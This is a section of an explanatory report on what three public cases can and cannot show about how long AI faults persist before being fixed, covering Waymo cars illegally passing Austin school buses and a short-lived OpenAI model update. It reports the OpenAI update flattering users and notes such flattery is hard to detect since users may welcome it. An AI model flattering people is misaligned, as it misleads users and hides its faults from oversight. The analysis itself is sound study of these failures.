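### What three public cases cannot show

These cases are not enough to estimate how long a typical gap lasts. A company that finds a fault and fixes it quietly may leave no public record, which makes the typical gap look longer than it is. Faults that nobody has noticed are also missing, and some of them may involve longer gaps than any described here.

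Even the recorded start of a gap depends on who was looking for violations. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any, and the school district found them only when it reviewed footage from its bus cameras after news of the incident in Atlanta. A district without such cameras might have found nothing. Flattery in a private conversation is even harder to detect, because the person being flattered may be pleased with the answer.

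The detailed chronologies come largely from Waymo and OpenAI, which decided what counted as the first sign of each problem. Waymo's report on the school-bus fault lists 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. That figure covers one behaviour Waymo had identified, while Austin counted every time a Waymo car illegally passed one of its school buses.

Three cases also cannot establish which interim policy works best. Keeping cars off freeways removed the hazard with moderate disruption, but a ban during school travel hours would have stopped the whole Austin service for more than eight hours a day. OpenAI could return to a familiar earlier model, and its faulty update had been in use for only a few days. To separate the effect of the policy from these differences, researchers would need records of many similar faults, including those that companies fixed before anyone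 outside noticed.
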